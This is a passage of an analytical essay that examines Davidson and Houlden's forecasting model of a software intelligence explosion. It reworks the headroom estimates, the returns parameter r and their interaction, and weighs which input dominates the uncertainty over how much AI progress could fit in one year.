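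No run in this simulation can make thirty years of progress, which would take 30 OOMs, so making that much progress in a year would need a new paradigm. One reader asked how a paradigm could bring large advances without much growth in effective compute, since effective compute is defined as the compute the old methods would have needed for the same result. Davidson replied that the gain would be enormous by the old measure but might look small by a measure suited to the new paradigm. He imagined a paradigm in which each doubling of compute improves AI as much as a thousandfold increase does today. Thirty OOMs by the old measure would then take only ten doublings, or about 3 OOMs, by the new one. The headroom estimate assumes that today's relation between compute and capability continues, so we can't use it to judge how likely such a change is.

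### The wider run

Davidson and Houlden made an arithmetic error when calculating the upper end of their range. They originally wrote that their high-end estimates for the seven possible gains over human learning added up to 12 OOMs, and lowered this to 10 because 12 seemed extreme and some of the gains might overlap. Lukas Finnveden added up the estimates (5 + 1 + 2.5 + 2 + 1 + 1.5 + 1) and got 14. He also doubted that this was so extreme, given that the question was what arbitrarily powerful technology could achieve.

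Davidson accepted the correction but kept 10 as the input for the main results. The allowance for overlap and implausibility rose from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10,000, but the reasons given for it stayed the same. This suggests that the 10 came more from a judgement about what sounded believable than from the itemised list.

He did rerun the online tool with 16 in place of 10. That is the full 14 OOMs plus another 2, in case some of the individual ranges were too low. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs between ASARA and human learning gives a total headroom of 6 to 22 OOMs. He summarised the changes in round numbers:

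| Outcome | Headroom of 6 to 16 OOMs | Headroom of 6 to 22 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years within one year | 57% | little change |
| At least 3 years within four months | 41% | little change |
| At least 10 years within one year | 18% | up about 10 points |
| At least 10 years within four months | 12% | up about 10 points |
| More than 15 years within four months | about 0% | about 10% |

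Much of this pattern follows from the share of draws that leave room for each amount of progress. Every draw in both ranges leaves room for three years of progress, so widening the range can't make that much possible in any more runs. It does raise the share with room for ten years from 60% to 75%, and the share with room for fifteen from 10% to 44%.

Those shares explain only part of the increase. If the chance of ten years of progress had risen in proportion to the share of draws above 10, it would have gone from 18% to about 22%. The rest comes from how the model lowers the returns parameter, r, as software approaches its ceiling. A run with room for eleven years of progress has to use nearly all of its headroom to reach ten, and by then r is close to zero. A run with room for twenty-two years reaches ten with less than half of its headroom used, when r has fallen less.

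The next table gives the lowest starting r at which a run reaches each outcome. The values come from the model's four lines of code, with the initial speed-up and the parallel-labour exponent set to their medians.

| Headroom | 3 years within one year | 10 years within one year | 15 years within four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 OOMs | 1.1 | impossible | impossible |
| 11 OOMs | 1.0 | 2.2 | impossible |
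| 16 OOMs | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 22 OOMs | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The first column changes little. Increasing the headroom from 6 to 22 OOMs raises the share of r draws high enough for three years from 53% to 61%, and most of that gain comes below 11 OOMs, in the part of the range that Davidson did not change. Finnveden estimated that the ceiling lowers the chance of three years by only 5 to 10%, so even a very distant ceiling could not raise that chance much.

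In the second column, raising headroom from 11 to 16 OOMs increases the share of r draws high enough for ten years from about 22% to about 39%. Raising it further to 22 OOMs increases the share only to about 44%. Even with ample room, a run reaches ten years in time only if r is comfortably above 1, and more headroom does not raise r.

Averaging these shares over each range of headroom gives a rough check on the simulation. For 6 to 16 OOMs, the chances are about 58% for three years of progress in one year, 18% for ten years in one year, and less than 1% for fifteen years in four months. For 6 to 22 OOMs, they are about 59%, 27% and 9%. These results are close to Davidson's, even though the calculation ignores the spread in two of the inputs, and they support reading his new range as 6 to 22 OOMs.

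Reversing the contested cut from 14 to 10 OOMs in the same calculation, without adding Davidson's further 2, gives a range of 6 to 20 OOMs and about a 25% chance of ten years of progress in one year. So most of the increase comes from using the list's actual sum of 14 OOMs.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that the median forecast in AI 2027, a well-known scenario, amounts to ten years of progress in 13 months, which is also close to ten years in one. They put the chance of progress at least that fast at about 20%. With the wider range, it would be closer to 30%.

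### The shape of the range

Widening the range is only one way to change the input. The Monte Carlo run treats every value between 6 and 16 OOMs as equally likely. But headroom is the sum of seven gains over human learning and the gap between ASARA and human learning, so it is 6 OOMs only if all of these are at their lowest values, and 20 only if all are at their highest.

If each gain is instead drawn independently from a log-uniform distribution over its stated range, and the gap to human learning from a uniform distribution between 2 and 6 OOMs, total headroom clusters around 13 OOMs, with about 90% of draws between 10 and 16. Roughly 95% of draws leave room for ten years of progress, compared with 60% in the published run. The chance of ten years of progress in one year is about 30%, slightly higher than with Davidson's wider range, and the chance of fifteen years in four months remains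 about 1%.

Taking the list at face value raises the ten-year result mainly by making low headroom unlikely. The discussion under the paper, however, was almost entirely about the upper end of the range.

The forecast then depends heavily on the allowance for overlap. If double counting inflates the total of the seven gains by 2 OOMs, the centre of the distribution falls to 11 OOMs and the chance of ten years of progress in one year drops back to about 18%. Davidson and Houlden mention the risk of double counting but don't estimate its size. They apply their correction only to the high end, which narrows the range, although overlapping gains would also lower the total at the low end.

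Assuming that the gains are independent probably makes the totals too concentrated. The ranges are based on guesses, and anyone who is too cautious about one possible gain is likely to be too cautious about the others. Such errors would spread the totals out in both directions. A flat range is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but its effects on the forecast are easy to miss because it is so simple.

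### Can anything justify an upper limit?

The objection behind Davidson's rerun goes beyond an error in addition. A commenter asked why a better learning algorithm should be worth at most a factor of 30, and why better data should improve learning by at most 300 times when nothing in the paper rules out three thousand or three million. The commenter read the paper carefully twice and found no argument for choosing a range of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude above human learning.

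Raising the upper ends for data quality and the learning algorithm to three million each would increase the sum of the high ends from 14 to 23 OOMs and put total headroom between 6 and 29 OOMs. With a flat distribution over that range, the chance of ten years of progress in one year would be about a third, only a few percentage points higher than with a range of 6 to 22 OOMs. However, runs with twenty or more years of progress would become possible, and their frequency would depend heavily on a number that nobody knows how to estimate.

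The commenter's main worry was that casual readers may see the paper's economic growth model, Monte Carlo run and dozens of pages of estimates and conclude that there must be substantial evidence behind the result. Another commenter argued that a calculation is only as accurate as its least accurate input, so an informal guess might be better than a sophisticated process. That person also suspected that the reasoning was circular, because any estimate of how far AI can improve already assumes answers to large open questions about intelligence and computation.

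Davidson disagreed that the model was too elaborate, because its inputs affect the output in simple ways that anyone can trace. He said the code helps him understand what his own guesses imply and lets others try different ones. The rerun, for example, showed that the three-year result barely depends on the disputed number, while the fifteen-year result depends on it almost completely. Readers couldn't have discovered this from an informal guess.

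He conceded much more about the number itself. He agreed that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions, and that he had probably understated the uncertainty. Although 16 OOMs above human learning seemed too high to him, he thought it was a reasonable upper bound. He also thought readers could reasonably raise the published probabilities in response. He removed the word "exactly" from the paper's opening description of what it would estimate, and added warnings about guesswork. He thought a week of research and expert interviews could substantially improve the estimate.

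But he rejected the claim that the paper contained no evidence about the size of an explosion, and gave five reasons:

- r may already be below 1 when ASARA arrives, in which case the explosion won't last long.
- Ten years of progress requires about 10 OOMs of efficiency gains. This is more than many technologies have achieved in their entire history, and comparable to all the progress in computing hardware.
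- The paper estimates the gap between ASARA and human learning, and a much larger or smaller gap would have changed the forecast.
- For some gains beyond human learning, such as giving a brain-sized system enough data, readers can see roughly where the numbers come from.
- The interviews might have turned up no large gains beyond the brain. They turned up several, which widened Davidson's own view of how big an explosion could be.

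These reasons don't all help equally with the commenter's question. The possibility that r is below 1 is a good reason to expect a small explosion, but it isn't evidence of how far away the limits are. The gap to human learning contributes at most 6 OOMs to the range, and the dispute is about what lies beyond that gap. The listed gains are mostly evidence that software can improve by at least several OOMs, whether or not their derivation is transparent. They can't show that the list is complete or that no item on it is much larger than people guessed. Of the five reasons, only the comparison with other technologies gives a reason to doubt very large headroom, so it matters how good that comparison is.

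### What history and physics suggest

The closest precedent is the efficiency of AI training itself, but it is weaker evidence for small gains than it first appears. Epoch AI measured a gain of 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) for GPT-2, while the headroom range begins at 6. However, Finnveden distinguishes gains at fixed performance from gains at fixed compute, and the former could run out after a few OOMs while the latter continued.

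Davidson knew of no data on efficiency gains at fixed compute, but he suggested a way to collect it. Researchers would train the best model they can today with the compute that GPT-2 or GPT-3 used. They would then use the scaling curves of that time, which relate compute to performance, to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match the new model. The ratio between the two amounts would be the efficiency gain at fixed compute. This estimate would depend on extending the old curves well beyond the models that produced them, but it would measure the quantity that headroom refers to.

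As an example of a much larger gain, Finnveden cited transistors, whose cost fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005, though he admitted the example was somewhat cherry-picked. Eight OOMs falls between the bottom of the headroom range and its median. The decline took 36 years, and factories and equipment improved throughout, so the example shows that a technology can improve by that much but not that better designs alone could achieve this on a fixed stock of equipment.

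Davidson had another reservation about the example because transistors started out far worse than anything evolution had produced. By his recollection, even today's best chips perform fewer operations per joule than the brain. Much of the improvement in hardware could therefore have been catching up with biology, whereas the disputed part of the headroom range is about how far AI could go beyond it.

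Davidson tried to estimate how much more energy-efficient than the brain computing could become before reaching a physical limit. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which he calculated would allow about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second on 20 watts achieves 5 × 10^13 per joule. The limit is therefore a little under 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) above the brain, although reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle exceed it.

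Six OOMs is well below the 14 that the listed software gains add up to, though Davidson noted that it is only about a factor of two smaller on a logarithmic scale. The comparison suggests that evolution can leave a lot of room for improvement even in energy use, which matters greatly to an animal. But it can't serve as a limit on software, because it concerns the number of operations per joule, while headroom concerns how much capability a developer can get from a given number of operations. No known physical law gives a similar limit for learning.

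Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts the room for gains at about 12 OOMs for software, about 6 for chip technology, and about 5 for producing more chips on Earth, or 14 if industry could capture all of the Sun's energy. Forethought adds that the limits for software and chip technology might be higher. The software figure is close to the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range, but it comes from the same research group, so the agreement is weak support. The chart shows the software and hardware estimates side by side, although the software estimate rests largely on guesses and physics constrains the hardware estimates much better.

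### How many years is an order of magnitude?

The headline results are in years of progress, so they also depend on how fast effective compute has grown recently. Davidson and Houlden use a tenfold increase (one OOM) per year. With a higher estimate, the same headroom equals fewer years of progress.

Other estimates in their paper and in related work would change the answer considerably. Not counting improvements made after training, Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency doubles every 8 or 9 months, which implies about 0.85 OOMs a year if growing compute contributes as much again. The year of 15-fold gains in Redwood Research's post is equivalent to 1.18 OOMs. The last row of the table below uses a hypothetical faster pace.

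| Growth in effective compute per year | 6 to 16 OOMs in years | Draws with room for ten years (6 to 16 OOMs) | Draws with room for ten years (6 to 22 OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-fold | 7 to 19 | 75% | 84% |
| 10-fold | 6 to 16 | 60% | 75% |
| 15-fold | 5 to 14 | 42% | 64% |
| 30-fold (hypothetical) | 4 to 11 | 12% | 45% |

Counting a year of progress as a 15-fold gain instead of a 10-fold one removes slightly more room at the ten-year threshold than Davidson's wider range added. With the original range and a 30-fold year, at most 12% of runs could ever make ten years of progress, however high r was. Three years of progress would still fit within the headroom drawn in every run, because it takes only about 4.4 OOMs even at 30-fold a year.

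A faster recent pace makes each year of progress a larger step, but the ceiling in OOMs stays the same, so fewer years of progress fit below it. The lower rows do not imply a milder explosion, because the initial speed-up in the model multiplies the recent pace of software progress. If that pace was higher than Davidson and Houlden assumed, software would gain more OOMs per month after ASARA, even though "ten years in one" would be less likely. Two forecasts that use different values for a recent year could therefore describe the same explosion and report quite different probabilities for it.

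## Are headroom and returns really separate inputs?

The runs described so far change either the headroom or the returns parameter, r, and hold the other fixed. The code makes this easy because users enter the two numbers separately. In the reasoning behind the model, however, they are connected in two ways. Headroom determines how fast r falls during the simulation, and a guess about headroom also went into r's starting value.

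### How r falls on the way to the ceiling

The default rule assumes that r falls in a straight line to zero at the ceiling, but r could fall differently. Davidson and Houlden point out that returns might worsen while software is still far from the limits, perhaps because many of the remaining improvements require huge experiments that a fixed stock of chips can't run. Or r might stay close to its starting value until software is within one order of magnitude of the limits.

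The table below shows first-year progress under three paths for r, with 11 OOMs of headroom and the other inputs at their medians. In the early-decline path, r is proportional to the cube of the share of headroom left, so it loses about half its value by the time a fifth of the headroom is used. This curve is only an illustration, and nobody has evidence for it in particular. The results come from running the four lines of code with a different rule for r.

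| Path of r | r starts at 0.6 | r starts at 1.2 | r starts at 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant until the ceiling | 1.6 years | 11 years | 11 years |
| Steady decline (default) | 1.5 years | 4.4 years | 10.3 years |
| Early decline | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 5.6 years |

When r starts well below 1, the path r takes hardly matters, because software doesn't improve enough for r to change much. At the median it matters a great deal: keeping r constant adds more than six years of progress to the first year without changing the headroom. By comparison, doubling the headroom from 7 to 14 OOMs under the default rule adds 1.3 years.

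The path of r also determines how much the assumed headroom matters. If r stays at 1.2 until the ceiling, every extra OOM of headroom adds a full year's worth of progress to the first year. Under the default rule, most of that extra headroom goes unused. A sensitivity analysis that changes only the headroom therefore measures its importance under one assumed path of r.

When Lukas Finnveden ran the full Monte Carlo with r held constant until software reached the ceiling, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from 18% to 33%. He noted that this is roughly the chance that r is above 1 (0.6) times the chance that the headroom exceeds ten years of progress (0.6). With no ceiling, he got about 60%.

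Davidson's wider headroom range, 6 to 22 OOMs, raised the same probability by about 10 points, so changing the path of r had a larger effect than adding six OOMs to the top of the range. The two changes can be combined arithmetically. If r is constant, nearly every run with room for ten years of progress and high enough values for the other inputs will achieve that progress. Widening the range should therefore raise the probability in proportion to the share of draws with enough room, which goes from 60% to 75%.

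| Chance of ten years in one year | Headroom of 6 to 16 OOMs | Headroom of 6 to 22 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Steady decline in r | 18% | about 28% |
| Constant r until the ceiling | 33% | about 41% |

The jump from 18% to 33% is easiest to explain with a run that has 11 OOMs of headroom. To make ten years of progress in one year, that run needs a starting r of about 2.2 under the default rule, but only about 1.16 if r stays constant. More than twice as many draws of r exceed the lower value as exceed the higher one.

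An early decline has the opposite effect. With the cubic curve, even a run that starts at the top of both ranges, with r at 3.6 and 16 OOMs of headroom, makes only about 9.6 years of progress in its first year at the median speed-up. The chance of ten years of progress in one year falls almost to zero. The chance of three years in one, which hardly changed when Davidson widened the range of headroom, falls from 57% to roughly 45%.

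Davidson leans towards an earlier decline in r than his model assumes. In reply to Finnveden, he described a case in which r is 4 today and the limits are 15 OOMs away. He saw a good chance that r would fall below 1 after a few OOMs. In his model, r stays above 1 for three-quarters of the distance, or a little over 11 OOMs, so he concluded that the model was too aggressive on this point. Elsewhere in the discussion of Davidson and Houlden's paper, he argued that r could fall like this because research labour would grow enormously during an explosion while compute grew much more slowly, and a shortage of experiments could then start to hold research back.

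His example is a good objection to the default rule, but it doesn't necessarily imply a small explosion. Suppose r falls from 4 to 1 over the first three OOMs and then declines steadily to zero over the remaining twelve. At the median speed-up, software still makes about nine years of progress in the first year, compared with nearly fifteen under the default rule. By the time r reaches 1, software is improving about 15 times as fast as it did at the start, and progress slows only gradually while r is slightly below 1. The explosion would end after a few OOMs only if r kept falling steeply after it passed 1.

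### A ceiling inside the growth equation

Instead of lowering r, a modeller can add a term to the growth equation that slows progress near the ceiling. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a general form for this, along with a specific version modelled on logistic growth, the S-shaped curve of a population that fills its habitat:

```
dA/dt = f(A) − g(A)
dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K
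```

A is some measure of AI capability or efficiency, and f(A) is how fast A would grow without a limit. The drag, g(A), starts close to zero and stays below f(A) until it equals f(A) at some level A*, where growth stops. In the second equation, the drag is f(A)²/K, where K is a large constant, so growth stops when f(A) reaches K.

This version stops growth much more abruptly than the default rule. With Davidson and Houlden's median exponents, f(A) is proportional to A^1.05, where A is the level of software. Three doublings below the ceiling, the drag reduces the growth rate by only about a tenth, and one doubling below it, by about half. Since one OOM of headroom corresponds to eight software doublings, nearly all of the slowdown happens in the last half OOM.

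In a median run with 88 doublings of headroom, growth under the logistic version would keep accelerating until about four doublings before the ceiling. Under the default rule, it stops accelerating after about fifteen doublings, with 73 left. Near the ceiling in the logistic version, the remaining gap would halve in roughly the time one doubling would otherwise have taken, so software would come very close to its limit within days. If the Monte Carlo run used the logistic version, its results should be close to Finnveden's 33%.

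Ord doesn't claim that growth will stop so abruptly. The general form also allows a drag that builds up slowly over many OOMs, and he suggests two causes for it. A system may run out of room for improvement as it approaches some kind of perfection, or it may strain under its growing size and complexity. The strain could stop progress long before software was near optimal.

He also suggests that, below any limit on intelligence itself, there may be lower ceilings set by the available energy and materials, by silicon chips, by neural networks as a type of algorithm, or by gaps in the training data. Progress might stall even earlier because of some limitation in the AI that started the process. Davidson and Houlden list possible gains over human learning to estimate how good software could be in principle. If progress stalled sooner for one of the reasons above, the headroom relevant to a forecast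 would be smaller, and we couldn't learn how much smaller by studying the physics of computation or the design of the brain.

Ord mentions in a footnote another way to think about the same equation. f(A) can stand for the actual relation between capability and progress, including whatever slows progress down, instead of an idealised relation from which a drag is subtracted. The ceiling is then the level at which f(A) falls to zero. On this reading, r and headroom describe the same curve. The starting value of r measures how favourable returns are at the beginning, and headroom is how far the curve extends before it reaches zero. A forecaster who estimates both still has to guess the shape in between, which the default model assumes is a straight line.

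Better measurements of r today would not be enough to determine that shape. Ord shows that returns over a limited period cannot establish whether growth would become infinite in a finite time, because that depends on the whole curve. His result concerns growth without a ceiling, but forecasting growth under a ceiling involves a similar problem. If two curves have the same ceiling and the same r when AI takes over research, one can still produce 2.9 years of progress in the following year and the other 11. Ord recommends looking at how returns have been changing as well as at their current level. A steady fall in r would suggest both the shape of the curve and roughly how much headroom is left.

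### The guess about headroom behind the starting value of r

Davidson and Houlden lower their median r from 1.7 to 1.2, using a guess that software is about 10 OOMs from its limits. Software may come to resemble other fields, most of which have more steeply diminishing returns. If r falls in equal steps to zero over those 10 OOMs, each OOM of progress lowers it by 0.17. They expect about 3 OOMs of progress by 2030, based on Epoch AI's estimate that pre-training algorithms improve by one OOM about every two years, so they subtract 0.51.

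They do this for a single value of headroom, but the rule gives a starting r for any other. If H is the assumed distance to the limits in OOMs, then

```
starting r = 1.7 × (1 − 3/H)
```

This formula and the values below are arithmetic based on their rule, not results they published. The meaning of H is ambiguous. The 10 OOMs in the calculation must be measured from today's software, because the next 3 OOMs are subtracted from them. Yet the paper refers the reader to its later estimate of 6 to 16 OOMs, which it counts from ASARA. If the limits are H OOMs beyond ASARA, they are H + 3 OOMs beyond today's software, and the starting value becomes 1.7 × H/(H + 3).

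| Headroom (OOMs) | Starting r, if counted from today | Starting r, if counted from ASARA |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.85 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 1.19 | 1.31 |
| 16 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| 22 | 1.47 | 1.50 |

The first column follows the paper's calculation as written. With a headroom of 6 OOMs, the median r is below 1, so progress in a typical run would slow down from the first day. The median reaches 1 at a headroom of about 7.3 OOMs. The second column counts headroom in the same way as the rest of the model, and its median r stays above 1 throughout the published range. It also implies that, with a headroom of 11 OOMs, the published median should be about 1.34 instead of 1.2. In both columns, a lower ceiling makes research less productive at the start of the simulation as well as later.

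Linking the starting r to headroom roughly triples the effect of headroom on a median run. With r fixed at 1.2, raising headroom from 7 to 14 OOMs increases first-year progress from 3.6 to 4.9 years. If the starting r changes with headroom, the same increase raises progress from 2.6 to 6.6 years using the first column's formula and from about 3.6 to 7.5 using the second's.

A reduction of this size matters because direct measurements of r are so imprecise. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that lie on both sides of 1 with very large uncertainty. It also describes the available measures of research inputs and outputs as very imperfect. When the data can't show whether r is above or below 1, a half-point adjustment based on a guess about the limits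 can easily determine which side the estimate falls on.

The adjustment also depends on the path of r, because Davidson and Houlden assume that r follows the same straight line before ASARA as in the simulation. A different curve therefore requires a different starting value. The next table makes both changes, using the paper's 10 OOMs, counted from today, and keeping its allowance of a factor of three on either side of the median.

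| Path of r | Median r when ASARA arrives | Chance that r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant until the ceiling | 1.7 | 74% |
| Steady decline | 1.2 | 58% |
| Early decline (cubic) | 0.6 | 25% |

Finnveden's run with a constant r kept the median at 1.2, so it included a reduction that makes sense only if r declines. Without that reduction, the chance of ten years of progress in one year would be about 40% instead of 33%. With the early decline, most runs would never accelerate. The disagreement over the path of r is therefore bigger than it appeared in the earlier comparison, because a forecaster's view of that path should also affect where the simulation starts.

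### What happens when the draws are independent

The Monte Carlo run draws headroom and r independently, so a low ceiling is as likely to be paired with high returns as with low ones. If a low ceiling implies a lower starting r, low values should occur together more often, and so should high values. That would make both very small and very large explosions more common.

Davidson and Houlden defend independent sampling only for r and the parallel-labour exponent, p, arguing that their best evidence is about r. This doesn't justify sampling r and headroom independently, because their estimate of r already contains an estimate of headroom. A different value for headroom should therefore change the estimate of r.

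The size of this effect depends on the result. In a rough calculation where the median r follows the first formula and the range stays at a factor of three either way, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 18% to about 20% with the published range of headroom, and from 27% to a little over 30% with the range of 6 to 22 OOMs. The overall chance of three years of progress in one barely changes, because the low-headroom runs that now fall short are offset by high-headroom runs that now succeed. These changes are small because the range for r covers a factor of nine, so shifting its centre by a few tenths has little effect on an average over all the draws. Davidson and Houlden expect their sampling procedure to matter much less than their uncertainty about the inputs, and that seems right for the headline figures, even with this pair of inputs.

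The link matters much more when estimating what a particular headroom would imply. The table below gives the share of r draws high enough to produce three years of progress in one year, with the initial speed-up and p held at their medians.

| Treatment of r | 6 OOMs | 22 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Same range for any headroom | 53% | 61% |
| Median follows headroom counted from today | 37% | 70% |
| Median follows headroom counted from ASARA | 50% | 71% |

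Davidson's finding that the three-year result hardly depends on headroom is weaker once r varies with headroom. Someone who became convinced that only 6 OOMs remained would have good reason to lower the three-year forecast, especially if those 6 were counted from today. The average over a wide range of headroom doesn't show this because errors at the two ends largely cancel.

The strength of the link is uncertain. The 1.7 comes from data on past research and does not depend on headroom. The assumed 3 OOMs of progress before ASARA could be too low if earlier AI systems speed up research. With 5 OOMs of progress before ASARA and limits 10 OOMs from today, the rule would lower r to 0.85. More progress before ASARA would lower both r and the headroom left after it.

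### Starting the simulation before ASARA

Davidson and Houlden's gradual-boost variant of the model avoids reducing r in advance. The simulation starts with today's AI, which adds 10% to the pace of software progress. Compute doubles twelve times over five years, a 4,096-fold increase, and the boost from AI rises in a straight line to a maximum drawn from the usual range of 2 to 32. Because this simulation includes the years before ASARA, they use the higher r of 1.7 and add 3 OOMs to the headroom.

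| Input | Main model | Gradual boost |
|---|---|---|
| Headroom (OOMs) | 6 to 16, median 11 | 9 to 19, median 14 |
| Returns parameter, r | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | 0.57 to 5.1, median 1.7 |

The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%, and the chance of the same progress in four months rises from 12% to 24%. The chance of three years of progress in one year rises only from 56% to 59%. At first sight, this looks like another effect of more headroom.

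But the variant assumes the same limits to software as the main model. Software is expected to cover the additional 3 OOMs before ASARA arrives, which brings the median headroom back to 11. The difference at that point is in r, which has fallen to about 1.34 under the default rule, compared with 1.2 in the main model. Counting the 10 OOMs in two ways produces the same discrepancy.

Davidson and Houlden don't report runs that change one input at a time. They say only that the higher values for r and headroom are presumably responsible for the variant's higher result. In an approximate calculation with the main model, using the variant's headroom alone would raise the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 18% to about 30%, and using its r alone would raise it to about 27%. Either change could account for most of the published increase to 32%, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.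 Using both would give about 45%, so something else in the variant must lower the result.

Davidson described a likely reason in the LessWrong discussion. Someone asked why accounting for earlier AI systems made the explosion larger when those systems should already have found many of the easy improvements. He replied that the variant would produce a slower takeoff than the main model if its inputs were left unchanged, but that removing the two adjustments outweighed the effect of modelling the earlier years. This surprised him, though he thought the variant was probably the best version of the model and deserved more sensitivity analysis.

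A difference in the variant's code also makes it harder to compare with the main model. The variant applies the full feedback from software to research when it calculates the length of each doubling, starting on the first day, when AI adds only 10% to progress and people still do most of the work. At the median r of 1.7, this feedback shortens each doubling by about 8% even before the boost from AI grows. Software progress can therefore speed up considerably during the five years that are supposed to lead up to full automation, which may explain part of the higher probability. Isolating the effect of headroom would require rerunning the variant with the same r and the same boost, changing only the ceiling.

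## Does headroom or the returns parameter dominate the uncertainty?

In Davidson and Houlden's model, ten years of AI progress in one year requires returns high enough for progress to accelerate and enough headroom for ten years of gains. Lukas Finnveden used the online tool to see how often each requirement prevents this, by removing one requirement at a time.

### Two obstacles to ten years in one

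He first removed the ceiling and left the other inputs unchanged. The returns parameter, r, then stays at its starting value for the whole run, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 18% to about 60%. The chance of any larger amount of progress in that year is the same, because without a ceiling, software improves without limit in a finite time whenever r is above 1. Finnveden presumed that the 60% was the chance that r exceeds 1. The stated range confirms this, since r is log-uniform between 0.4 and 3.6, which makes the chance ln(3.6)/ln(9), or 58%.

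The match is this close because the model counts the fastest twelve months anywhere in a run, not the twelve months after deployment. With r fixed at 1.05 and the other inputs at their medians, the modelled software level takes a little over three years to become infinite. The run counts as a success despite an unremarkable first year, because progress in its final year is unlimited. A low initial speed-up only delays that final year.

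Finnveden then restored the ceiling and set r to 3.6, the top of its range. The chance of ten years of progress in one year was again about 60%, and the chance of ten years in four months was the same. With returns this high, almost any run with enough headroom succeeds, and 60% of the headroom range lies above 10 orders of magnitude (OOMs).

If both conditions must hold and the draws are independent, the chance is 0.58 × 0.60, or 35%. This is close to the 33% from Finnveden's run with a constant r. The main model gives a lower figure because r falls during a run, so both inputs need some margin. Finnveden suggested requiring 11 OOMs of headroom and an r of 1.5. He put the chance of the first at about half, the second at a bit below half, and both together at roughly 20%. The stated ranges give 50% and 40%, which multiply to 20%.

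The boundary between success and failure is a curve, which the two fixed margins only approximate. The next table shows the starting r that a run needs to succeed at each level of headroom, with the initial speed-up and the parallel-labour exponent, p, at their medians. These values and the other calculated figures below come from the model's four lines of code and its stated ranges.

| Headroom (OOMs) | Lowest starting r for ten years in one | Share of r draws above it |
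|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | 2.5 | 16% |
| 11 | 2.2 | 22% |
| 12 | 1.9 | 29% |
| 13 | 1.7 | 33% |
| 14 | 1.6 | 36% |
| 16 | 1.5 | 39% |

Headroom matters most just above 10 OOMs. Raising it from 10.5 to 12 OOMs nearly doubles the share of r draws that succeed, while raising it from 12 to 16 adds only ten percentage points.

The table also shows that a low r is a bigger obstacle than limited headroom, although Finnveden's two experiments each give 60%. Too low an r rules out about 61% of draws even with 16 OOMs of headroom, while too little headroom rules out 40% whatever r is. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because setting r to 3.6 stays within its stated range, whereas removing the ceiling on headroom goes far beyond the range for headroom. Raising headroom only to the top of its range increases the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 39%.

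### The ranking changes with the outcome

The same two experiments can be run for other amounts of progress. In the table below, the 57% and 18% are published results, the figures of about 60% for ten years are Finnveden's, and the rest are calculations.

| Outcome | Main model | Ceiling removed | r set to 3.6 | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress accelerates after deployment | 58% | 58% | 100% | r alone |
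| At least 3 years in one year | 57% | 65% | 100% | r, then the initial speed-up |
| At least 10 years in one year | 18% | about 60% | about 60% | r and headroom |
| At least 15 years in one year | about 1% | about 60% | 10% at most | headroom |
| At least 20 years in one year | 0% | about 60% | 0% | headroom alone |

Whether progress accelerates at all depends only on r, since even the lowest headroom in the range leaves room for a few faster doublings.

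For three years of progress, removing the ceiling adds about 8 points, consistent with Finnveden's estimate that the ceiling subtracts 5 to 10. The initial speed-up matters more. With 11 OOMs of headroom, a run that starts with an r of 0.8 needs an initial speed-up of about 18 to make three years of progress in one year. At an r of 1.0 it needs about 8, and at 1.2 about 5. From an r of about 1.5 upwards, software accelerates enough on its own that the lowest speed-up in the range is sufficient, while below about 0.7 even the highest speed-up is too low.

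This fits Finnveden's view that r was somewhat more important than the speed-up, though a high or low speed-up could flip the result when r was near 1. The speed-up affects the result in only about a third of r draws. In about 27% of draws, r is too low for any speed-up in the range to be enough, and in about 40%, r is high enough that any speed-up in the range is enough.

At ten years, the speed-up loses most of its influence. Finnveden found it could move the probability by 5 to 10 points. Ten years of progress is 80 software doublings, and over that many doublings the feedback governed by r matters more than the initial pace.

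The chance of fifteen years of progress depends almost entirely on headroom, because only a tenth of the draws leave room for that much. Even if returns were certain to be excellent, the chance would rise only to one in ten. But this is partly a result of the range Davidson and Houlden chose for headroom. It stops at 16 OOMs, so the low probability mostly reflects that upper bound.

### What "dominates" can mean

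Saying that one input dominates can mean that the forecast changes most per unit of that input, that it changes most across that input's plausible range, or that the input explains the largest share of the variance in outcomes. Inputs can rank differently on these measures.

The per-unit measure is the easiest to calculate but the hardest to interpret. Moving the whole headroom range up by one OOM, to 7–17 OOMs, raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 18% to about 22%. Raising every value of r by about 16%, which moves the median from 1.2 to 1.4, has the same effect. r matters more than headroom if a 16% error in r is more likely than a one-OOM error in headroom, but we can't determine which is more likely from the model.

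Which parameter matters more also depends on the starting point. One more order of magnitude of headroom adds only about a seventh of a year to first-year progress when r is 1.2, but nearly nine-tenths of a year when r is 2.4. Raising r above 2.4 adds little, because the run already uses more than 90% of the available headroom.

The second measure is how much the result changes when one input moves from the bottom of its range to the top while the others keep varying. This avoids the problem of units, and "tornado charts" usually rank inputs this way.

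The third measure takes into account how likely the values in between are. Let Y be 1 if a run reaches the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. The share of the variance in Y that an input X explains on its own is

```
first-order share of X = Var( E[Y | X] ) / Var(Y)
```

where E[Y | X] is the chance of the outcome once X is known. Statisticians call this share a first-order Sobol index. For ten years in one year, Var(Y) is 0.18 × 0.82, or about 0.148. Knowing the headroom changes the chance to zero if it is below 10 OOMs and to as much as 39% if it is 16. The variance of that chance across the headroom range is about 0.027, so headroom alone explains about 18% of the variance in the outcome.

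The table compares the second and third measures. The figures are rough and were calculated with p fixed at its median. For the ten-year variance shares for r and headroom, the initial speed-up was also fixed at 8.

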